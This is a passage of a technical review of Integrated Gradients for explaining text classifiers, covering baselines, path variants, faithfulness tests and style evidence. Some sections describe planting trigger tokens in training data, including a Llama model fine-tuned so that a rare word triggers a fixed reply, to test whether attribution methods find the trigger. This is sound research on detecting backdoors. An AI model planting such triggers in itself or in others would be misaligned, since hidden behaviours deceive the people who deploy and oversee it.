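Flat paths also occur for other reasons. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a forerunner of the IG paper, scaled the pixel values of 30 photographs up from zero and tracked the activations in an image network. In the deepest layer examined, the direction of the activations hardly changed after the pixels reached 60% of their full values.

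Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, writing that IG depends heavily on the baseline and the path and can underrate influence near sharp transitions. They joined part of a story to a scientific passage, added a question about the science, and applied IG to the answers of four language models. For every model, IG gave more weight to the irrelevant story than to the words marked as evidence. This does not show that the path was at fault, because the models may have used the story. The models also generate text from left to right, unlike BERT. The size of the scores is hard to interpret because the paper reports values of up to 5.10 for a measure that, as defined, cannot exceed 1.

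### Zero, [PAD], [MASK] and mean baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues say that a baseline should give an output near zero and contain no signal. They admit that a text of all-zero embeddings, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. They defend it only by arguing that unimportant words tend to have short embeddings.

The output at the baseline matters because of completeness. Suppose a classifier gives "translation" a probability of 80% for a text of only padding, and 95% for a real paragraph. The attributions of all the words in the paragraph then add up to 15 percentage points, however much evidence the words contain. For two equally common styles, a probability near zero isn't neutral either, because it means near certainty about the other style. A neutral baseline would give 50%, or a difference of 0 between the logits.

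Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output for texts made up entirely of [MASK] or [PAD] tokens. The values are presumably logits, since some are above 1:

| Text made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

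For texts of 25 tokens or more, [MASK] is close to neutral and [PAD] is not. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed the [PAD] embedding. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers [MASK] for a different reason. An untrained [PAD] embedding could by chance be close to a word with a specific meaning, whereas pretraining has taught the model to treat [MASK] as a stand-in for any word.

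Researchers usually compare baselines by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how the prediction changes. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted label's probability when they delete the top 20% of words, and higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop when they keep only those words, and lower is better. Enguehard applied both measures to BERT classifiers of film reviews. Changing the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] raised IG's comprehensiveness from 0.235 to 0.345 on SST2, a set of single sentences, and from 0.117 to 0.302 on longer reviews from IMDB.

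Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, came to the opposite conclusion. They applied Integrated Gradients to a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the ability to set goals and pursue them. On tweets, film reviews and stories about verbal aggression, they compared four baselines: zeros, [PAD], [MASK] and the mean of all RoBERTa's input embeddings. The differences were small, but [MASK] was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and, when they kept few words, on sufficiency. The other three were about equal. The model's output at the baseline was lowest with zeros for nearly all text lengths, and highest with the mean.

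RoBERTa can't explain the disagreement, because [MASK] also improved Enguehard's results for RoBERTa. The task or details of the ranking may explain it. For example, Aghababaei and colleagues removed words with large scores of either sign, so they also removed words that were evidence against agency.

They also measured the relative error in completeness:

$$\mathrm{AE} = \left|\frac{\sum_i A_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)}{F(x) - F(x')}\right|$$

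This error was smallest with [MASK], slightly larger with zeros and largest with [PAD] and the mean. Using more than 300 steps reduced it little further. The good result for zeros shows that the path did not collapse in this model as *LibraGrad* describes for a single normalisation. After weighing all the measures, Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros and 300 steps.

The completeness check tests only how well the sum approximates the integral. It can't identify the right baseline. In the example with "the" and "bilbao", two baselines gave opposite signs and both passed. Errors on two tokens can also cancel out in the total. But a poor total need not change the ranking much. When Enguehard raised the number of steps from 50 to 250, the completeness gap shrank from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. Aghababaei and colleagues also saw almost no change in comprehensiveness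 or sufficiency above 50 steps.

Other researchers avoid choosing a special token. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) object that zeros are informative unless the model happens to treat them as empty. Their method, which is not a form of IG, learns a replacement vector and a rule for masking as many tokens as possible without changing the output.

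Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead train the model so that [MASK] becomes a suitable baseline. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. A fully masked text is therefore an input the model was trained on, and it contains no information about the words. Zeros and [PAD] are not used this way in training, and the researchers consider them unsuitable baselines for models that predict the next word.

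BERT is in between. Its pretraining hid only 15% of the tokens, so it was rarely if ever trained on a text consisting only of [MASK], and ordinary fine-tuning uses no [MASK] tokens. Researchers could add masked texts during fine-tuning to bring the baseline closer to the training data. But even Steerling-8B was trained only on whole words and whole [MASK] tokens, so only the two ends of the path between them match its training inputs. Madsen and colleagues incorrectly describe the whole path as a series of states that the model was trained on.

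IG also gives a score of zero to any token that is identical to the baseline. This is a problem for *LIG* (2026), which applies IG inside single Transformer layers. One of its baselines for the attention step replaces every input with the vector of the token whose output *LIG* is explaining, so that token's contribution to itself is always zero. *LIG* therefore takes this contribution from a zero baseline and rescales it by the ratio of the other tokens' total scores under the two baselines.

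Researchers may filter the scores before displaying them. Aghababaei and colleagues hide punctuation, words that count against the overall result, and words with below-average scores. This makes long sentences easier to read, but in a style classifier it would hide the weak, widely spread evidence that function words and punctuation might provide.

### Paths through real words

Halfway between a zero baseline and a text, every embedding has half its usual values. No word has such an embedding, so the point does not correspond to any text. The same is true with a [PAD] or [MASK] baseline, where each embedding is a mixture of the word's and the filler's. Training did not determine how the classifier should respond to such points, yet their gradients make up most of the score. Rare words may be affected more because they have fewer close neighbours. Li and colleagues describe "holes" around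 rare words in which meaning may be poorly defined.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. Discretized IG starts at the word's embedding and looks for the next point among its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. The chosen neighbour is called the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step, and another picks the one with the most dimensions already between the word and the baseline.

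The method then adjusts the anchor so that the path never moves away from the baseline in any dimension. It keeps every value that lies between the word and the baseline, and replaces every other value with the word's value moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way to the baseline. For example, if the word is $(1, 1)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$, the anchor is $(0.6, 1.2)$ and $m = 10$, the method keeps 0.6, which lies between 0 and 1, and replaces 1.2 with 0.9. The next point on the path is $(0.6, 0.9)$. The search continues from the anchor until the path has $m$ steps. Each dimension's score is the sum of its gradients, each multiplied by the size of the step in that dimension.

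For BERT on SST2, the average distance between points on the path and the nearest real word fell from 0.302 with IG to 0.249 or 0.173 with the two versions of Sanyal and Ren's method. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 to 0.292 or 0.272. Sanyal and Ren report improvements in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, all on sentiment.

It's less clear that closeness to real words caused the gains. The correlation between distance from real words and the main measure of quality averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, anchors chosen at random from the whole vocabulary still achieved about 90% of the improvement on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews.

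A winding path also makes the integral harder to approximate. Adding steps to Discretized IG changes the path, and this increased the completeness error. Sanyal and Ren therefore insert midpoints between existing points. In one test, three rounds of insertion reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% but made the quality measure slightly worse.

To control the path, Sinha Roy and Kundu's method, Uniform Discretized IG, places evenly spaced points on the straight line from [MASK] to the word, searches for an anchor near each point, and adjusts the anchors as before. On BERT, its median completeness error was between 15% and 26% on the three sentiment datasets, compared with 44% to 110% for Discretized IG. These errors are far above the 5% that Sanyal and Ren use as a limit. Sinha Roy and Kundu also measured an error of 33% for Discretized IG with DistilBERT on SST2, which conflicts with Sanyal and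 Ren's figures.

### One word at a time

Enguehard objects that these paths also change all words at once, because a sentence in which every word is partway along its path might have a very different meaning from the original. For each word, Sequential IG moves that word in a straight line from [MASK] to its real embedding and keeps all the others fixed. It then divides all scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order.

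Completeness now holds separately for each word. Before the division, the exact score of word $i$ is

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar x^{\,i})$$

where $\bar x^{\,i}$ is the original text with only that word replaced by [MASK]. This is the change in output that one would get by masking the word and running the classifier again. With enough steps, Sequential IG therefore ranks words exactly as masking them one at a time would, and the path makes no difference. The length of an embedding gives a word no advantage beyond its actual effect on the output.

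But Sequential IG brings back the problem that IG was designed to solve. In the earlier example $F(t,s) = \min(1,\ t+s)$, where either cue is enough for the full output, Sequential IG with a baseline of zero gives each cue a score of zero instead of 0.5. The same problem would affect a style classifier that finds the same evidence in many function words, because masking any one of them changes the output little. The scores also no longer add up to the difference in output between the text and a fully masked text. On SST2, the average gap was 4.82 with Sequential IG and 0.304 with ordinary IG.

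### Gains in tests that use masking

The table gives the comprehensiveness that Enguehard measured for BERT with each method and baseline:

| Dataset | Baseline | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | [PAD] | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| SST2 | [MASK] | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | [PAD] | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 |
| IMDB | [MASK] | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | [PAD] | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.360 |
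| Rotten Tomatoes | [MASK] | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |

Discretized IG beats ordinary IG on all three datasets when the baseline is [PAD], but loses on all of them when it is [MASK]. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the idea that IG's main problem is the distance between the points on its path and real words. Changing the baseline affected ordinary IG more than switching to a discretized path did.

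This also makes the gains of Uniform Discretized IG hard to interpret. Sinha Roy and Kundu changed the path and the baseline together, and their figures for ordinary IG on SST2 match Sanyal and Ren's results with [PAD]. Uniform Discretized IG reached a comprehensiveness of 0.293 for BERT on SST2, which is lower than the 0.345 that Enguehard obtained for ordinary IG just by switching the baseline to [MASK]. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments may differ in other ways.

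Sequential IG has the best score in every row of the table, but the test is biased towards it. Comprehensiveness measures how well a method finds words whose removal changes the prediction, and Sequential IG in effect measures that change for each word. Its high scores therefore don't show that it better explains how the classifier combines all its evidence. Aghababaei and colleagues found that Sequential IG improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens, while taking 4.66 seconds per short text instead of 0.45.

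Another common measure, log-odds, is circular in a more obvious way. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the predicted label's probability after masking the top words to its probability before, so −0.67 means that the probability typically falls to about half. Sanyal and Ren replaced the words with [PAD], which was also the baseline of their attribution methods. A method that starts from [PAD] measures the effect of moving from [PAD] to the word, so it has an advantage in a test that replaces the word with [PAD].

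Enguehard's results suggest that the choice of replacement can affect log-odds considerably. Gradient × input has no baseline, so its scores should be the same whether the other methods use [PAD] or [MASK]. Yet for BERT on SST2, its log-odds were −0.454 in the [PAD] comparison and −0.263 in the [MASK] comparison, while its comprehensiveness was 0.092 in both. The filler token in the test probably changed along with the baseline. Log-odds are therefore unsuitable for comparing the two baselines, but the improvement in IG's comprehensiveness still holds.

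Deleting words avoids that circularity but also creates unnatural texts. Most of these comparisons concern sentiment, where a few words such as "hideous" or "remarkable" can decide the label, so they don't show which baseline or path would correctly rank names and function words in a style classifier. Separating IG's errors from the model's tendencies requires a classifier known to use a particular cue. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) plants such cues to test eight versions of IG, which vary the baseline (zero or [MASK]), the number of steps (100 or 1,000) and the output (probabilities or logits).

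## How reliably does Integrated Gradients find a shortcut known to be in the model?

Researchers taught BERT classifiers a shortcut, so they knew which words decided the label. With the best overall settings, Integrated Gradients (IG) ranked a planted word first in 71% of short film reviews and 99% of long ones. When the shortcut involved two words, IG often missed one of them.

Without a known answer, it is hard to choose between methods that disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues applied four methods to a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction for a sentence containing the name "eastwood". The name had the highest score in the sentence when measured by the size of the gradient, and a middling score with IG. It scored lowest with both gradient × input and LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.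 A researcher who suspects that the classifier relies on names could therefore find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

### A rule planted in the training data

Bastings and colleagues copied texts from existing collections, inserted artificial tokens at random positions and set each label according to a rule. They added these tokens to BERT's vocabulary for the purpose, so no original text could contradict the rule. The altered copies made each training set 20% larger. There were three rules:

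- **Single token.** A text with the token "#0" has label 0, and a text with "#1" has label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the 3 means little by itself. For these rules, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, to give BERT examples in which that token had no effect.

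They then checked that BERT had learned each rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing, so the other words in these texts did not reveal the label. On unaltered texts, learning the rule lowered BERT's accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

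This check is necessary because a model may ignore a cue that predicts the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give the example of the word "never" in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The odds that one sentence contradicts the other are 2.86 times as high when the word is present, but this does not show that BERT uses it. To find out which patterns a classifier uses, they had a language model rewrite texts to remove the suspected pattern but keep the meaning, then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. This confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, but none in sentiment classification.

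### Precision on BERT

The main measure is precision, which for the single-token rule is the proportion of texts in which the planted token has the highest score. For the other rules, it is the average proportion of the two planted tokens that rank in the top two. A random ranking would put the single token first in about 6% of texts from SST2, which have 20 tokens on average, and almost never in the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long. The third collection consists of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

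The IG columns use 100 steps, and logits unless the heading says otherwise:

| Collection and rule | Length of gradient | IG, zeros | IG, [PAD] | IG, [MASK] | IG, [MASK], probabilities | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
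| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

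With logits, [MASK] was the best or joint best of the three baselines in eight of the nine rows. But Integrated Gradients with [MASK] never did better than LIME, and it matched the L2 norm of the gradient only on the single-token shortcut in IMDB. The L2 norm is a simpler method that needs no baseline or path. It takes the 768 gradients of a token at the input and calculates the length of the vector they form.

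A precision of about 0.5 on a two-token rule can mean that a method finds one token and misses the other. On IMDB, with the token-in-context rule and the [MASK] baseline, a reader had to go through an average of 110 words in IG's ranking to find both tokens, compared with two when words were ranked by the length of the gradient.

Some of IG's misses on these rules may come from how it divides credit between tokens. If BERT computes the token-in-context rule in a way that resembles $\min(x_1, x_2)$, IG can give one token all the credit without violating its axioms, but someone looking for the shortcut would still miss the other token. This explanation does not apply to the single-token results.

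The length of the gradient may work less well on other networks. On an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. On the same kind of network, IG with a baseline of zeros found the single token in at least 99% of texts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its input to its output. Their figures come from one trained model per setting, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

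### Why the zero baseline did so badly

For BERT, IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine rows. It made no difference whether IG used logits or probabilities, or 100 steps or 1,000.

Layer normalisation could explain this if they applied IG to the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings, where the path from zeros is almost entirely flat. If the output is the same at every point $\alpha x$ on the path, the gradient at $\alpha x$ must be $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$. With $m$ evenly spaced points, the score of token $t$ becomes

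$$A_t \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k}\, g_t\cdot x_t = \left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m\right) g_t\cdot x_t$$

where $g_t$ is the token's gradient at the input and $g_t \cdot x_t$ is its gradient × input score. The factor in brackets is 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000. It is the same for every token, so IG ranks the tokens exactly as gradient × input does. Normalisation also makes each product $g_t\cdot x_t$ almost zero, so rounding errors may decide much of the ranking.

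This explanation is an inference from the matching figures. If it is right, the 0.29 on SST2 does not apply to IG at the word embeddings alone, and is compatible with the good results Aghababaei and colleagues got with zeros on RoBERTa.

### Steps, outputs and the reduction to one number

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 also helped little with the [MASK] baseline. Precision changed by at most 0.02 when IG explained logits. When IG explained probabilities, precision on the token-in-context rule rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB, but the other results hardly changed.

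The choice between logits and probabilities mattered more. With [MASK], switching to probabilities lowered the precision for the single token from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.69 to 0.27 on the toxicity data. A likely reason is that the gradient of a probability $p$ depends on how certain the classifier is. If $z$ is the logit, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

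The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Scores computed from probabilities therefore depend mostly on the part of the path where $p$ is near 0.5, which may be short. With logits, the rest of the path counts too.

Whether a method works can also depend on how it reduces a vector to a single number. On the single-token rule in SST2, the length of the gradient had a precision of 0.99, while the average of the same 768 numbers had a precision of 0.41. Positive and negative numbers cancel in an average, so the vector $(3,-3)$ has an average of 0 but a length of 4.2. In BERT, the cancellation is complete in theory, because normalisation subtracts each vector's mean. Adding the same constant to all 768 numbers in a vector therefore doesn't change the output, so the numbers in its gradient must add up to zero.

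IG can't simply use vector lengths instead of sums, because completeness holds only for sums. A length also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the label. In a style classifier, the length of the gradient could show that a place name matters, but not that it pushes the prediction towards "translation".

### A trigger word in a language model

Later tests have given mixed results. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to respond with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the rare word "Bumfuzzle". They then compared five attribution methods by the share of the positive score that fell on this trigger word, where 1 is the best result.

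Two versions of the model both responded to the trigger every time, but the second was trained much more forcefully, which reduced its accuracy on a set of maths problems from about 50% to 8%.

| Method | First version | More forcefully trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one feature at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
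| IG | −0.006 | 0.040 |

IG came last on both versions. Like Sanyal and Ren, Lee and colleagues suspect the straight path is the cause. They used an empty or white-space token as the baseline, so the result doesn't show how IG would have done with [MASK], which Llama lacks. The test also suits deletion, since the model's behaviour depends on whether one word is present. No method did well on the first version, although that version of the model followed the rule just as consistently as the second.

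The same benchmark includes small networks that Lee and colleagues built by hand to compute simple functions of a few numbers. IG's error was zero on several of these, including weighted sums and logical "and" and "or". IG can therefore recover some known rules, and its poor result on text may come from the discrete input, the baseline or the size of the network.

### Better results in deletion tests

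IG looks better in *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which compared nine attribution methods on ten measures of faithfulness without planting a shortcut. Most of the measures remove or restore words in order of their scores and track how the prediction changes. Others test whether the total score of a set of words correlates with the effect of removing them. The text models were an LSTM and a plain Transformer, trained on film reviews and news articles. IG used a baseline of zeros and only 20 steps.

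For the LSTM on film reviews, IG came first on three of the ten measures and had the second-best average rank, 3.3, behind the method the paper proposes. For the Transformer on the same reviews, its average rank was worse, at 5.6, but it beat the plain gradient on seven measures. On news articles, IG and the plain gradient had nearly identical values throughout.

Neither text model was BERT, so these results don't directly contradict the planted-token test. The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same model, for several reasons.

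The planted-token test uses only the top one or two places in IG's ranking. If IG ranks the planted token fifth and everything else correctly, its precision on that text is zero. A deletion measure depends on the order of many words, so it would penalise this error much less.

Deletion measures also favor methods that distinguish words supporting the prediction from words opposing it. Suppose a negative film review contains the word "great". The gradient for "great" may be long because the word counts strongly against the negative label. Removing it strengthens the negative prediction, which lowers the score of any method that ranked the word highly. The planted-token test has no such penalty, because the tokens that decide the label support the prediction. This may be one reason gradient length does so well on that test.

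Finally, deletion can miss a word's importance when another word in the text can stand in for it. The planted texts avoid this problem because they contain no substitute for the shortcut.

The measures also disagree with each other. For the Transformer on film reviews, Kernel SHAP came first, at 0.979, on a measure that correlates scores with changes in the output, but last when Guo and colleagues removed its top words in order. *DMDIntel* (2026) found a similar conflict for IG on hate speech. Masking IG's top words reduced accuracy considerably because they included the explicit slurs and other target terms, but IG missed words whose importance depended on context.

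*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) provides another kind of known answer. It has 1,610 sentences, each written in a female, a male and a non-binary version that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "her". A BERT classifier must tell the versions apart, so the altered words are the correct answer. This test is closer to a style task than one with a made-up token, since the content stays nearly the same and the cues include pronouns. But the altered words only show how the versions differ, and BERT may also respond to other words because of associations from pretraining. Wilming and colleagues found that attribution methods matched the altered words better when fine-tuning or retraining included BERT's embeddings. A mismatch can therefore come from the model as well as from the method.

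### IG and SHAP on dementia transcripts

Most researchers have no planted shortcut to check against in their own classifier, so they may compare two methods instead. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) did this in *Behind the [MASK]* for a BERT model that recognises dementia from speech transcripts. The speakers in the test data all describe the Cookie Theft picture, in which a boy in a kitchen reaches for a cookie jar. The model places the transcript in a prompt that ends with a diagnosis of [MASK] and predicts the missing word. It was right for 83% of 48 test transcripts, compared with 81% for an ordinary BERT classifier.

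Their August 2026 study lists the ten tokens with the highest average IG scores towards dementia and the ten with the lowest. Sorted by what they concern, they are:

| Kind of token | Towards dementia | Away from dementia |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | reach (0.25), cookies (0.11) | lid (−0.14), cabinets (−0.10), curtains (−0.10), washing (−0.08) |
| Manner of speech | something (0.18), anything (0.13), well (0.07) | okay (−0.52), guess (−0.11), uh (−0.08) |
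| Unclear | out (0.18), quiet (0.09), nice (0.07), no (0.06), by (0.06) | laughing (−0.08), off (−0.07), xx (−0.07) |

"Quiet" and "laughing" may describe people in the picture, and "xx" is probably a transcriber's mark. Vague words such as "something" could plausibly indicate trouble finding the right word. Words that describe the picture aren't shortcuts the way "bilbao" is in the translation data, because everyone had the same topic. Someone who mentions the curtains may be giving a more complete description.

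Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde then applied SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words. The two methods agreed on the direction of the contribution for only 11 of these 20 tokens, about what chance would produce. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.362. With 20 tokens, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than one time in ten.

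IG and SHAP both counted "reach" and "well" towards dementia and "guess" against it. "Cookies" counted towards dementia with IG but against it with SHAP. Like IG's, SHAP's most prominent words included both picture vocabulary and conversational words, so the methods highlighted similar kinds of words but often differed on individual ones.

Some of the disagreement between IG and SHAP may come from differences between models. The IG scores are averages over five separately trained models, while the SHAP scores come from only one of them. The IG score for "cookies" averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.19 across models, so its sign could easily differ from one model to the next.

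The researchers also masked the 20% of tokens that IG ranked highest for dementia in the prompt-based classifier, then restored them. Restoring them should have raised the predicted probability of dementia, but it lowered the probability by 3.5 points on average. In the same test on the ordinary BERT classifier, using that classifier's own IG scores, the probability rose by 8.1 points. IG's ranking was therefore more useful for the ordinary classifier.

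Closer agreement between methods would not have proved them right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used film reviews to compare SHAP, IG and gradient × input on features inside the language model GPT-2. The methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but only poorly with the measured effect of switching features off or strengthening them. Gradient-based methods use much of the same information, so they can easily be wrong in the same way.

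### When topic words are missing from the top

A planted word is the easiest case for a method that scores single words, because it is one token, it always decides the label, and no other word in the text can replace it. Bastings and colleagues chose such shortcuts partly because people could hardly recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a few highlighted words.

Topic cues in a style classifier are usually weaker than a single decisive word. "Bilbao" makes "translation" more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a paragraph may contain several other words that also make that label more likely. If IG misses a decisive word in 29% of short reviews even with a [MASK] baseline and logits, it may well miss cues like these. The classifier may therefore rely on topic even when IG highlights no topic words.

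Weak cues can still affect many predictions. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticise earlier planted-shortcut tests for using only extreme cases. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews. Putting the "negative" actor in positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor in negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. In another experiment, even rarer names that matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

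Whenever IG failed to rank the single planted token first, it also made the opposite error of giving the top rank to a word that carried no information about the label. A highlighted place name in one paragraph could be such an error. Averaging over many texts, as Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues did for "bilbao", reduces errors that vary from text to text, but it doesn't remove any consistent tendency of IG to favour certain words.

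## Can scores for single words show a style that is spread over a whole text?

Scores for single words can show a style that is spread over a whole text if someone adds them up, but a reader who looks for the highest-scoring words will usually miss it. Even when IG computes every score correctly, the evidence may be split among many tiny scores, depend on combinations of words, or disappear when researchers average scores over a collection. Some researchers therefore highlight whole passages instead of listing words. Others build systems that explain their decisions through measured features or written descriptions of style.

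### Many small scores

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text consists of forty function words with an IG score of 0.02 each and one name with a score of 0.3. Together, the function words contribute 0.8 to the output, almost three quarters of the total of 1.1. But if the colour scale runs from zero to the highest score, each function word gets only 7% of the full colour and looks almost white.

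Filtering the display makes this worse. Aghababaei and colleagues hide words with below-average scores. The average score in the example is 0.027, so their filter would leave only the name.

Because of completeness, one can add up the scores of all function words, all punctuation marks and all names, and compare the totals. But if IG gave each of the 40 function words 0.01 too much, their total would be 0.4 too high, which is more than the name's entire score. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.06. One also has to assign each word to a group, which is difficult for a verb like "sagte" because its single score covers both its tense and its meaning.

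### Credit for combinations of words

Some marks of style exist only in combinations. In the German past form "hat gesagt", for example, neither word marks the form by itself, since "hat" can simply mean "has". Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 if "hat" and "gesagt" are present, and suppose that a classifier computes $F = xy$, so that it responds only to the pair. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path, and the slope with respect to $x$ is $y = \alpha$. Hence

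$$\mathrm{IG}_x = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \frac12$$

and the same for $y$. A classifier that computes $G = (x+y)/2$ gives each word a score of one half as well. Deleting "hat" would remove all of the evidence in $F$ but only half of it in $G$, and the two heat maps would be identical.

Word order is even harder to show. Suppose a classifier treats "however" as evidence for an author at the start of a sentence and against that author in the middle. IG might give the word 0.4 in one text and −0.4 in another (again, invented numbers). Both scores are correct, but neither heat map shows that the position made the difference. IG at the word embeddings gives the position embeddings no score of their own. If both positions are equally common, the average score of "however" is zero, and a useful mark of style is left off the list of top words. IG's trouble with planted rules that involved two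 tokens may have a similar cause.

Second-order methods give scores to pairs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which applies IG twice. It computes the IG score of word $i$, then treats that score as the output to explain and computes how much word $j$ contributes to it:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \mathrm{IG}_j\big(\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\big)$$

For two different words $i$ and $j$, $\Gamma_{ij}$ is their interaction. A word's main effect, $\Gamma_{ii}$, is its IG score minus its interactions. All the entries add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input.

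For $F = xy$, the IG score of $x$ is $xy/2$, and applying IG to this for $y$ gives $xy/4$. The results for the two classifiers are:

| Entry | $F = xy$ | $G = (x+y)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of "hat" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Main effect of "gesagt" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Interaction, in each direction | 1/4 | 0 |

Integrated Hessians can therefore distinguish the two classifiers. But the method gives "hat" a main effect of 1/4 in $F$, although "hat" has no effect in $F$ without "gesagt". It is better at detecting that a pair of words matters than at measuring how much of the output depends on that pair.

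Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews. The model classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. They also found that several negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively in a negative review, because each additional adjective adds less to the negative prediction. Function words typical of the same author might behave similarly.

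On artificial data with 20 known interactions, Integrated Hessians identified the most important pairs sooner than every competing method except one, which takes much longer to compute. The method needs second derivatives, which are zero in networks that use the common ReLU function, but BERT uses a smooth function.

These experiments did not involve style. Scores for pairs can also be diluted even more than scores for single words. A paragraph of 80 tokens has 3,160 pairs, so if a style depends on many of them, each could get a tiny score. Clause order and sentence length also involve more than two words at a time.

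### Averages and totals

Averaging each word's scores over a collection favours rare words. Suppose that a name occurs twice with a score of 0.5 each time, and a comma occurs 10,000 times with a score of 0.01. The name has the higher average, but its scores add up to 1, while the comma's add up to 100. If the collection has 1,000 texts, commas contribute 0.1 to the output per text on average, and the name contributes 0.001.

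Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues ranked tokens by their average score over the test set to make the best-known list of translation tokens. They mention no minimum frequency, and their top 20 for originals includes "1732" and "ruth", which are unlikely to be common in parliamentary debates. Borah and colleagues also used averages for the lists they made after masking names, as did Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde for the dementia transcripts.

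Ranking tokens by total score rather than average would probably change the translation list considerably. The semicolon averaged 0.46, slightly less than "bilbao" at 0.53, but semicolons are surely far more frequent, so their total is probably much higher. Commas and function words with low averages could also move up. Requiring a minimum frequency would change the list less, since it would remove tokens like "1732" but leave common words with low averages near the bottom.

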